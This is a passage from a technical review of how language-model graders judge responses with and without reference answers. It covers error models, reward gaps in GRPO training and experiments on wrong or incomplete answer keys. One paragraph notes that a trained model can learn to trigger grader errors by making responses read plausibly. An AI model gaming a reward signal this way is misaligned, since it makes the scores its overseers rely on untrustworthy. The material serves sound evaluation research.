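| Qwen3 14B | 74% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.29 | 78% / 0.46 | 78% / 0.48 |

For three of the four graders, the weighted rating orders pairs four to six points better than the written number does. For absolute ratings, the subject here, it is no better. The other two versions are mostly worse, partly because the probability of "yes" is nearly always close to 0 or 1. The weighted rating fails badly with Qwen3 14B, and Prometheus did not follow the prompts for the first two versions at all. The remedy removes the random variation and most of the ties, but the score can still be wrong. It also takes the score straight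 after the prompt, before the grader has written any critique.

### What a verdict can depend on

No way of reading a score helps if the grader lacks the facts it needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a system that answers questions from retrieved passages. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages didn't include the cost. A grader that saw only the reply found no error in any of three runs. But one passage gave a price range per square foot, and the grader flagged the reply once it saw the passages.

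The general argument takes two situations in which the same reply deserves different verdicts because the passages give a price in one but not in the other. If the grader has the same input and knowledge in both, it accepts the reply with the same probability, v. It is then right with probability v in one situation and 1 − v in the other, which averages one half if the two are equally likely, however capable the grader is. This is a simple case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source.

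Kumar and colleagues, who work for the company Hosho, tested three graders whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one set of claims, the graders' balanced accuracy was 57–59% without the source documents and 78–80% with them. Kumar and colleagues don't treat the lower figures as a proven limit on grading without a source. Most of the numerical predictions they drew from their theory failed.

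The argument applies to reference answers only for some kinds of questions. A mathematics question already determines its answer, so strictly speaking a reference adds no information. It saves the grader a computation that the grader might get wrong. A reference does add information when the question is about a private document or an event after the grader's training.

### A simple error model

Where the answer follows from the question, the grader's skill is what counts, and a small model can show roughly how much. Suppose a grader solves the question and accepts a response if the two answers match. Let

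- s be the probability that the grader's own answer is right;
- e be the probability that it compares two answers wrongly;
- c be the probability that, when both the grader and the response are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

The grader accepts a correct response if its own answer is right and it compares properly, or if its own answer is wrong and it mistakes the two for a match:

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e.

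It accepts a wrong response if it has the right answer but compares badly, or if it has made the same mistake:

se + (1 − s)c.

The second formula leaves out comparison errors when both answers are wrong. Including these errors would add about 1.3 percentage points in the last row of the table below and less than half a point in the other rows. The same formulas apply to a reference-guided grader, with s as the probability that the reference is right. The values in the table are invented, and the last column is the difference between the two acceptance rates.

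| Grader | s | e | c | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-free | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.684 | 0.118 | 0.57 |
| Reference-guided | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.932 | 0.042 | 0.89 |
| Reference-free, easy questions | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.868 | 0.066 | 0.80 |
| Reference-free, very hard questions | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.224 | 0.248 | −0.02 |

On these figures, the reference-free grader rejects nearly a third of correct responses and accepts about one in eight wrong ones. On very hard questions, it accepts wrong responses slightly more often than correct ones. The acceptance rate for correct responses minus the rate for wrong ones is s(1 − 2e) − (1 − s)(c − e). Starting from the first row, raising s by 0.1 increases this gap by about 0.12, while lowering c by 0.1 increases it by only 0.03.

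The right value for c is uncertain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two multiple-choice leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other, against 13% and 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. Open questions offer many more ways to be wrong, which should make c smaller. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an experiment that used the majority answer as the reference. Only 37% of these references were right, but 92% of the verdicts were right. The second figure overstates how well this worked. If every question had the same number of responses and the checker compared them perfectly, 87% of the verdicts on questions with a wrong reference were right. All of these correct verdicts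 were rejections, since any response that matches a wrong reference is wrong.

Choosing a grader from another model family may not lower c by much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same true-or-false claims and read the verdicts from the models' activations. With one type of probe, errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within a family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families.

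### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes that s is the same for correct and wrong responses. In practice, correct responses come mostly from easy questions, which the grader can also solve. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On the easy ones, s is 0.95 and the responding model gets 90% right. On the hard ones, s is 0.45 and it gets 30% right. The average s is still 0.7, but the grader now accepts 80% of the correct responses and 17% of the wrong ones. Both figures are higher than in the first row of the table.

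The model predicts that graders will reject more correct responses as questions get harder, and the experiments of Zhou and colleagues support this. Gupta and Joshi give the rejection rates as 0.6% for the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% for the hardest. The model also predicts more false acceptances on hard questions, but Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend there. Wrong answers to hard questions may be more varied, which would lower c as s falls.

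The model's most serious omission is that a grader may accept a response because it looks plausible. In the model, the false acceptance rate is an average of e and c, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Yet Qwen2.5-72B failed to reject 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. Either the two models share nearly all their mistakes on those problems, or the grader often wasn't solving and comparing. Suppose the grader in the first row goes by plausibility half the time, and in those cases accepts 95% of correct responses and 80% of wrong ones. It would then accept more of the correct responses overall (82%), but it would also accept 46% of the wrong ones and distinguish the two less well, with the gap between the two rates falling from 0.57 to 0.36.

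The model also leaves out questions with several acceptable answers, graders that check steps, and checkers that make one kind of error more often than the other, as rule-based checkers do.

### The reward gap

In training, acceptance usually earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0. A correct response therefore earns 1 minus the false rejection rate on average, and a wrong one earns the false acceptance rate. The difference is

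J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

This is the gap in the table, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is also the factor by which a grader shrinks the difference between two models' benchmark scores.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J does in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. From each response's reward, GRPO subtracts the average for all responses to the same question, and it divides the result by the standard deviation. Writing p for the share of wrong responses, η for the learning rate and σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, they get

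dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)².

If J is positive, training eliminates wrong responses. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, wrong responses replace correct ones. Training runs on Python problems with artificial errors showed the same change of direction at J = 0. When half the responses are wrong, J / σ is 2 for a perfect grader, about 1.78 for the reference-guided grader in the table and about 1.16 for the reference-free one. The model would then learn a little under two-thirds as fast with the reference-free grader as with the reference-guided one, and in this theory it would reach the same final state with either.

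*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) includes the penalty that many training runs impose for moving too far from the original model. With this penalty, a model trained on error-prone rewards still improves on its starting point, but it settles at a strictly lower accuracy than error-free rewards would give, however long training lasts. This is compatible with the result from Rad and colleagues, who get full recovery only without the penalty.

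Neither result fits a solve-and-compare grader well. If the grader reaches the same answer each time it sees a question, its errors cluster by question. In the first row of the table, it answers 70% of questions correctly, and the gap on those questions is 0.92. On the other 30%, it accepts 4% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, so the gap is −0.26 and the reward favours the grader's own wrong answer. The average gap of 0.57 doesn't reflect this difference. El Mansouri and colleagues let the error rates vary between questions, but their result about the final accuracy assumes that the gap is positive. Both sets of equations follow one question at a time, so they don't show whether what a model learns from the 70% would carry over to the rest.

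Plausibility causes a different problem. The theory assumes that the grader's errors are random given whether a response is correct. But if an error depends on how the response reads, a model can learn to cause it, and J may then change during training. Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent theory for such errors, and they call this absence the largest gap in the field.

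## Experiments that add or remove a correct reference answer

In the error model above, a reference-guided grader does better mainly because the answer it compares against is more often right. Several teams have measured this advantage by having a model grade the same responses with and without a correct reference answer.

### Twelve graders on one test set

Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench from 41 open collections of general, logical and mathematical reasoning questions. They left out proofs and open-ended questions and sampled 2,000 questions for each of four answer types: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and short text. Twenty-two models answered all 8,000 questions. Llama-3.3-70B first labelled the 176,000 responses as correct or wrong, and the researchers kept two of each per question. At least two people then labelled each of these responses, and another annotator settled disagreements.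 The final set has 1,000 questions, 250 of each type, with one correct and one wrong response to each question.

Twelve models graded the set with and without the reference answers. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Grader | Without reference | With reference | Gain from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.15 | 93.80 | 13.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.30 | 92.35 | 15.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.90 | 95.80 | 16.90 |
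| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.25 | 94.00 | 15.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.75 | 94.00 | 18.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.40 | 92.00 | 17.60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.10 | 81.10 | 19.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73.95 | 90.01 | 16.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.00 | 83.25 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.10 | 73.05 | 8.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.35 | 60.95 | 5.60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.50 | 44.15 | −0.35 |

Qwen3-32B misjudged 84 of the 2,000 responses when it had the reference and 422 when it did not. The smallest model gained nothing from the reference because it could hardly grade responses with or without it. Its accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because many of its replies contained no valid verdict.

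For Qwen3-32B, J (the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses) is 0.92 with the reference and 0.58 without it. The invented figures in the error model gave similar values, 0.89 and 0.57. This similarity doesn't confirm the model, because we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the extra mistakes were false acceptances or false rejections.

The drop includes the effect of the different instructions in the two prompts. It also depends on how hard the questions are. The set includes only questions that drew both correct and wrong responses from the 22 models. A grader much stronger than those models could solve most of these questions, so its drop would probably be smaller.

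### Expert labels for long answers

The reference answers in VerifyBench are short, but Krumdick and colleagues tested long ones that include the full reasoning. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, each of which took about an hour to create and check. One question is how a two-year telephone lease, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, affects a company's accounts after nine months. The reference answer shows the steps that lead to an expense of $7,875.

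The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. The standard MT-Bench procedure gives the grader reference answers written by GPT-4 for these questions, and 15 of the 40 were faulty. Some had the wrong final answer, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning. In one case, GPT-4 made a sign error, got an area of 0 for a triangle whose area is 3, and concluded that its corners lay on a straight line. The researchers corrected the faulty references before running their own tests.

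Six models answered all 200 questions. Without the ambiguous cases, 1,036 of the 1,200 expert-labelled responses remained for single grading. Five of the six models then served as graders, with no reference, with an answer of their own as the reference, or with the expert reference. Because the experts had also marked these models' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions each grader could answer from those it couldn't. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the grader and the experts:

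| Grader | Could answer: none | Own | Expert | Could not answer: none | Own | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, all five graders were close to chance on questions they couldn't answer. The expert reference raised their kappa by 0.47 to 0.65 on those questions and by 0.12 to 0.23 on questions they could answer. A second set of prompts gave similar results.

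GPT-4o's kappa with the expert reference was higher on the questions it couldn't answer (0.81) than on those it could (0.59). The easier questions had few wrong responses, and that imbalance lowers kappa, so GPT-4o probably didn't grade the harder questions better. Measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the reference mattered much more on the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer. Removing the expert reference lowered F1 from 0.84 to 0.34 on those questions, but only from 0.86 to 0.83 on the questions it could answer. The estimates for the questions it couldn't answer are rough, with a margin of about 0.13 either way.

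The experts' labelling method somewhat favours the reference-guided graders. The experts saw the reference while they marked, and their guidelines required them to grade as if it were correct. A grader given the same reference will agree with them partly because both are comparing the response with it, including when a sound solution uses a different approach.

### What makes a reference useful

Some of the other references in the experiment help to separate these effects. GPT-4o wrote answers of its own, people picked out the correct ones, and all five graders used them as references. The next table covers only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and pools the five graders:

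| Reference given to the grader | All these questions | Grader could answer | Grader could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The checked GPT-4o answers gave about two-thirds of the benefit of the expert references, even though the experts hadn't used them for marking. So most of the gain doesn't depend on the grader seeing the same text the experts used. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference has to be correct but needn't be written by a person. This would make references easier to produce, since checking an answer usually takes less work than writing one.

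Giving a grader its own unchecked answer, rather than a correct reference, made little consistent difference within either group of questions in the first table. But over all questions, it raised kappa for four of the five graders, including Phi-4, which rose from 0.27 to 0.47 despite not improving in either group. The likely reason is that Phi-4 had accepted many responses to questions it couldn't answer, and its own wrong answers then led it to reject most of them. Agreement rose because most of those responses were wrong. But Phi-4 still couldn't tell which few were correct, so a model trained on such verdicts would learn nothing useful from those questions.

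Using its own answer as the reference also makes a grader more lenient towards its own responses. With every kind of reference, the graders wrongly accepted more of their own responses than of other models' responses. This difference was particularly large with no reference or a self-written one, and smaller with an expert reference.

People created the deliberately wrong references by editing the expert answers to reach a different conclusion in the same style. The prompt still stated that the reference was always correct. A grader that followed this instruction would have rejected nearly everything, for a kappa of about 0. The actual kappa was 0.21, so the graders departed from the instruction often enough to accept some correct responses. Usually they did so by mistakenly claiming that the response agreed with the reference. But GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference. In one case, the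 reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, and GPT-4o pointed out the error and marked the response as correct. The researchers saw graders overrule the reference only with GPT-4o, the strongest of the five.

A wrong reference hurt grading more than a random one, which had about the same overall effect as no reference. A grader can easily ignore a reference on another topic, but one with a single changed number looks like a real solution.

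### A frontier model in November 2026

All these graders are now old. The closest test of a current model is *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026), which used Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models as graders. Its 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, which have a crystalline light-absorbing layer. Some ask for a number from a single paper, and others for a count, a median or a trend across many papers. A program computed the reference answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems, all built on Qwen3-14B but with different ways of finding information, wrote 4,530 responses, of which 20.4% were correct.

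| Grader | Reference | Kappa | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Opus's near-perfect score with the reference is less impressive than it looks, because the grader only had to find the figure in a few sentences of prose and apply a rule it had been given. A program set the correct labels by comparing each response with the reference under fixed tolerances, such as 5% for a median, and the grader received both the reference and the tolerance. The two small models still made many mistakes on this task.

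Without the reference, Opus couldn't work out the answers by reasoning, because they depend on a database it couldn't see. In the previous section's terms, the reference supplied missing information rather than just saving a computation. On questions about comparisons and trends, Opus's kappa was at most 0.09 without the reference and at least 0.90 with it. Giving Opus the passages the systems had retrieved, up to eight per question, raised its overall kappa only from 0.557 to 0.576, because eight passages aren't enough to determine a median over hundreds of papers.

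Better evidence did help with responses from the one system that queried the database directly. Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong responses when it saw only the question and the response, 26.0% when it also saw the database queries and their results, and 0.8% when it had the reference. The queries and results helped because they let Opus spot faults such as a query that computed a mean when the question asked for a median.

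No published experiment seems to make the same comparison with a 2026 frontier model on questions that a grader could work out for itself, such as mathematics. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tests only grading with a reference answer. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The graders were 96.5% accurate on average, but that figure is partly circular. If at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on a verdict, the researchers treated it as correct, and they decided only the remaining 47 cases by hand. A mistake that nearly all the graders shared would therefore count as correct.

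It is an open question how much worse these models would grade without the reference. The results for GPT-4o suggest that the loss is small on questions a grader can answer, and these models can answer many more questions than GPT-4o could. On questions they can't answer, the loss could still be as large as before.

### Why a small grader with a reference can win

In all three experiments that tested both conditions, a small model with a reference answer did better than a much larger model without one. On VerifyBench, Qwen3-4B was 92.00% accurate with the reference, while Qwen3-235B was 80.15% accurate without it. On the expert-labelled responses, Qwen 2.5 7B had an overall kappa of 0.63 with the expert reference, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without one. On the solar-cell questions, Qwen3-8B had a kappa of 0.621 with the reference and Opus 5.5 had 0.557 without it, although their accuracy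 was nearly the same (85.0% and 84.9%).

One explanation, based on the error model, is that a good reference makes s (the chance that the comparison answer is right) high for any grader. A small model's weakness then shows mainly in e (the rate of comparison errors).

Suppose a small grader has a perfect reference but gets 10% of its comparisons wrong, so the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses is 0.8. A large grader without a reference gets only 1% of comparisons wrong, and when its own answer and the response are both wrong, they match 30% of the time. The large grader has to solve about 86% of the questions to reach the same gap, so it is the better grader on easy questions but not on hard ones.

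Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, observed that models could judge accurately with a reference even when they had first answered the question wrongly. But the grader must still be able to compare two answers. Even with the reference, Llama-3.2-3B was only 60.95% accurate on VerifyBench, worse than most of the other models were without it.

### Rejecting correct responses or accepting wrong ones

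In the error model, the hypothetical reference-free grader rejected 32% of correct responses and accepted 12% of wrong ones. If real graders work that way, their false rejection rate should be higher than their false acceptance rate.

Kumar and colleagues used questions from HaluEval, a test set that pairs a correct answer to each question with a made-up one, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each answer separately. With the reference, its balanced accuracy was 0.919, and it rejected only 4.4% of correct responses. Correct responses were easy to accept because they simply repeated the reference. With only the question and the response, its balanced accuracy was 0.645, and it rejected 54% of correct responses. These two figures imply that it accepted about 17% of the wrong ones.

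In the error model, with comparison errors still at 4%, these rates correspond to a grader whose own answer is correct for 46% of the questions and matches the response's wrong answer 28% of the time when both are wrong. The 46% is plausible, because two other models answered these questions correctly 32% and 45% of the time without supporting material. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the grader to form a belief about the answer and use it as the reference. When they withheld the question as well, the grader rejected only 20% of correct responses and its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. They also changed the wording of the prompt, so withholding the question may not account for all of the improvement.

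Opus 5.5 also followed the predicted pattern on the solar-cell questions, rejecting 30.7% of correct responses and accepting 11.1% of wrong ones. The near-exact match with the invented figures is a coincidence, because Opus couldn't have solved most of these questions. It seems to have relied partly on the kind of response, treating those based on a database query as more trustworthy whether or not they were right. The reported figures imply that it accepted about 84% of the correct responses and 47% of the wrong ones from the system that queried the database, compared with about 58% and 7% from the other five systems.

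The small models behaved differently. Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% of wrong responses and rejected 22.4% of correct ones, and Qwen3-14B made both errors at similar rates. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) also reports that graders tended to accept wrong answers. Working in three languages, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala first tested what each grader knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though this extreme is a poor guide to the typical rate. In a sample that people had also graded, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts. Girrbach and colleagues found similar generosity in numerical ratings.

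The solve-and-compare model therefore describes only some graders. A grader that lacks the knowledge to form its own answer may accept any response that reads well. This would explain why the weaker models tended to err by accepting wrong answers on the solar-cell questions, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

Whether a grader seems generous also depends on what share of the responses are correct. Opus rejected correct responses at nearly three times the rate at which it accepted wrong ones. But there were about four times as many wrong responses, so it accepted roughly 400 wrong ones and rejected about 280 correct ones. It therefore put the overall accuracy of the six systems at 23.0%, when the true figure was 20.4%. If its error rates were the same for every system, Opus would overrate those with a true accuracy below about 27% and underrate those above it.

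The error rates differed between systems, though. At the average rates, the database system, which was 52.6% accurate, would have scored about 42%, but Opus gave it 66.4%. Without the reference, Opus still ranked the six systems roughly in the right order, reversing two of the 15 pairs, but the two Qwen models ranked the worst system first. That system answered from memory, with no access to papers or data, and was right 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong responses, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%.

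## Experiments with wrong, incomplete or non-unique reference answers

Most of the references in the previous section had been checked by people or computed from data by a program. Ordinary answer keys are less reliable. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, the set of very hard questions mentioned earlier. The auditors confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The eight models they tested were 7–10 points more accurate on the new version than on the old one, and 30–40 points more accurate on items where the question or answer had been wrong.

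One error can make many reference answers wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a set of 300 tax questions whose reference answers came from a program. The instructions set a minimum of zero for one of the amounts, but the program omitted this rule. Adding it changed 27 of the reference answers.

### When the reference contradicts what the grader knows

A grader that notices a wrong reference can follow it or rely on its own knowledge. To test which they do, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones. For a question about who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced the correct reference, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, an actor. The grader then judged a response naming Shere Khan and one naming Bing Russell against each reference. The right verdict depends only on the reference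 provided, so "Bing Russell" should pass when the reference is Bing Russell.

The researchers used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type, such as a person or a number. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, for example that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. People checked the swaps and the responses.

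Thirteen models graded the responses. The table shows results, in per cent, for six of them with random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. This combination produced the largest drops for most models.

| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the response that matches the swapped reference | Rejects the truly correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
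| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-think | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-think | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

A grader that always followed the reference would score 100% in both of the last two columns, which cover only the swapped references. GPT-4o usually rejected both the response that matched the reference and the true answer, as if a response had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. Qwen3-4B-think usually accepted both, as if either kind of agreement were enough. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the true answer more often than the response that matched the reference, so it graded largely from its own knowledge.

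Lee and colleagues write that all the graders had substantial drops, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. GPT-4o lost 27 to 49 points with random swaps. Larger models didn't follow the reference answer more reliably than smaller ones, but models that reason before answering did better. On NQ-Open, Qwen3-30B lost 28.9 points and its reasoning version lost 7.2. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the failure may be less common among current graders, but the study doesn't include any of them.

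Several other results suggest that the graders' own beliefs caused the errors. The drop almost disappeared when the researchers took questions that a grader had answered differently from the key and used the grader's answer as the new reference. Graders could evidently compare a response with a reference when they agreed with that reference. Swapping in a famous person caused more errors than swapping in an obscure one. Graders also followed the reference more readily on fast-changing facts, about which they probably had weaker beliefs.

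The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The next table gives the average drop in accuracy over the four question sets, in percentage points:

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Explicit instruction to use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 39.3 | 7.6 |
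| Majority of several reasoned verdicts | 41.1 | 5.7 |

With random swaps, two-thirds of the drop remained even when the explicit instruction told the model that the reference might differ from its knowledge and that it should not overrule the reference. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps but not, on average, with random ones. The researchers read 50 critiques from random swaps in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o had overruled the reference because it contradicted the model's knowledge. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the response repeated the error, and then rejected the response.

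Random swaps are a poor model of the mistakes in real answer keys, which seldom contain answers as implausible as an actor's name for the villain of *The Jungle Book*. Plausible swaps are closer to real mistakes, and most graders followed them fairly well. On NQ-Open, eleven of the thirteen graders rejected more than 80% of the truly correct responses when the reference was plausible but wrong. A correct response will therefore usually fail when the key contains an ordinary error.

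### Whether the grader should obey

Lee and colleagues count this adherence to the reference as success. They argue that a reference-guided grader is instructed to judge agreement with the reference, and that its own knowledge may be outdated or wrong for the region in question. Some test sets also deliberately use made-up facts to test whether a model relies on the text it is given. If the grader overrules those references, its grades no longer measure this.

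But a grader that follows the reference answer also repeats its mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that checks contracts for violations. A faulty program had labelled one contract as compliant even though a human reviewer had noted that it was missing tax clauses. The system correctly reported the missing clauses, but the grader followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm.

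A short calculation shows when each policy is better. Suppose the reference is right with probability r and the grader's own answer is right with probability s, independently of each other. If exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the reference are

r(1 − s) to s(1 − r),

so the reference deserves more trust whenever r is greater than s. With the earlier invented values of 0.97 for the reference and 0.7 for the grader, the reference is right in 93% of these conflicts. If only 75% of the references are right and the grader can answer 90% of the questions, the grader is right in 75% of them. Obedience therefore suits a clean key, while overruling suits a faulty key and a strong grader.

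It is rarely clear how likely a grader is to be right about a particular question, and *Do Before You Judge* warns that a confident but mistaken grader may penalise correct responses. To overrule a wrong reference usefully, a grader must also accept correct responses that contradict it. GPT-4o often rejected responses that matched a swapped reference, but it also rejected at least 85% of the correct ones. With the long worked answers of Krumdick and colleagues, however, it did sometimes accept a correct response against a wrong reference.

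A grader could instead follow the reference in its verdict and report any disagreement separately, so that people can check the reference. Lee and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest training graders on examples where the right verdict requires following a reference that contradicts the answer the grader would give. This would make graders follow references more often, so their accuracy would depend more on the references being correct.

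### References that leave out correct answers

A list of correct reference answers can still lead a grader to reject correct responses if it omits other acceptable answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied this with short factual questions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. People labelled each answer by looking up the facts instead of comparing the answer with the references.

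A grader given the references labeled 624 answers as "correct" or "incorrect". It accepted only 5 wrong answers but rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. Some references covered only part of a correct answer, such as the end of a river when the question asked for both its source and its end. Others contained errors. An audit of 52 reference lists rated 38 as acceptable and 11 as partly wrong, and left 3 unresolved.

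Feng and colleagues then drew 998 new answers from EVOUNA, which has its own reference-based labels, and had people label 400 of them. They estimate that about 4% of the answers marked correct in EVOUNA are factually wrong, while about 30% of those marked incorrect are factually right. A match with a reference is therefore strong evidence that a response is correct, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. The sample had about equal numbers of each label, so these percentages may not hold for a typical set of answers.

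Rule-based checkers have the same asymmetry. Like the hybrid checker, Feng and colleagues' grader, FactForm, gives responses that fail the first comparison a second check:

1. A language model writes search queries from the question alone, and a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia.
2. The model condenses the passages into a short factual note. It hasn't seen the response, so the response can't influence what it looks for.
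3. The grader compares the response with the references. If they match, the note plays no part.
4. If they don't match, the note decides. If there is no note or it doesn't settle the matter, the grader may use its own knowledge.

A program turns these decisions into a score between 0 and 1, with a penalty for a false statement about what the question asks. The grader's estimate of the probability that the response is correct counts for 10% of the score.

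One question asks for the largest city in Ohio. The response is Columbus, but the outdated reference list gives Cleveland. The yes/no grader scored the response 0. FactForm found no match in the references, then checked the note, which supported Columbus, and scored the response 1.

The next table compares four set-ups on the new answers. Balanced error is the average of the other two columns, so lower is better.

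| Grader | Balanced error | Mean score given to wrong answers | Mean shortfall from 1 on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, references only | 0.112 | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Yes/no, references and note | 0.095 | 0.006 | 0.184 |
| FactForm without the note | 0.087 | 0.059 | 0.115 |
| FactForm | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Retrieved facts help both kinds of grader, but they aren't the main reason for FactForm's advantage. The yes/no grader rejected nearly as many correct answers with the note of retrieved facts as without it. Its prompt required a complete answer and allowed it to use only the supplied evidence. FactForm rejected far fewer even without the note, when it could use its own knowledge after a mismatch. But it was also more lenient with wrong answers than the yes/no grader.

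Retrieved facts made a larger difference on 26 correct answers from the earlier development data that were marked incorrect in EVOUNA. Graders with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, and graders with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

Retrieval can also introduce errors. On a question about which Beaufort scale number equates to a gale, the reference answer was 8 and the response was 9. A loosely worded note described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9, so FactForm accepted the response, which the annotators had marked wrong.

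FactForm's extra steps aren't worthwhile for every answer key. On the new answers that EVOUNA marks as correct, the yes/no grader given only the references had a lower balanced error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). Feng and colleagues acknowledge that complete and current references are hard to beat, and FactForm costs about four times as much per answer. Its advantage also depends on the model. The table's figures all come from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, on the answers that every grader scored, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071, against 0.050 to 0.051 for the reference-based graders, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

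### References that are one good answer among many

No list of references could cover every acceptable summary of a news article, since two good summaries may select different facts. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a human-written reference summary still helps. They used 310 machine-written summaries from FRANK, a test set in which people have marked each sentence as factually consistent with the article or not. The sample had 320 sentences with errors and 312 without. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in the summaries under four conditions:

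| What the grader saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Sentences with errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 93% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 95% | 85% |
| Source article | 0.769 | 84% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 93% | 70% |

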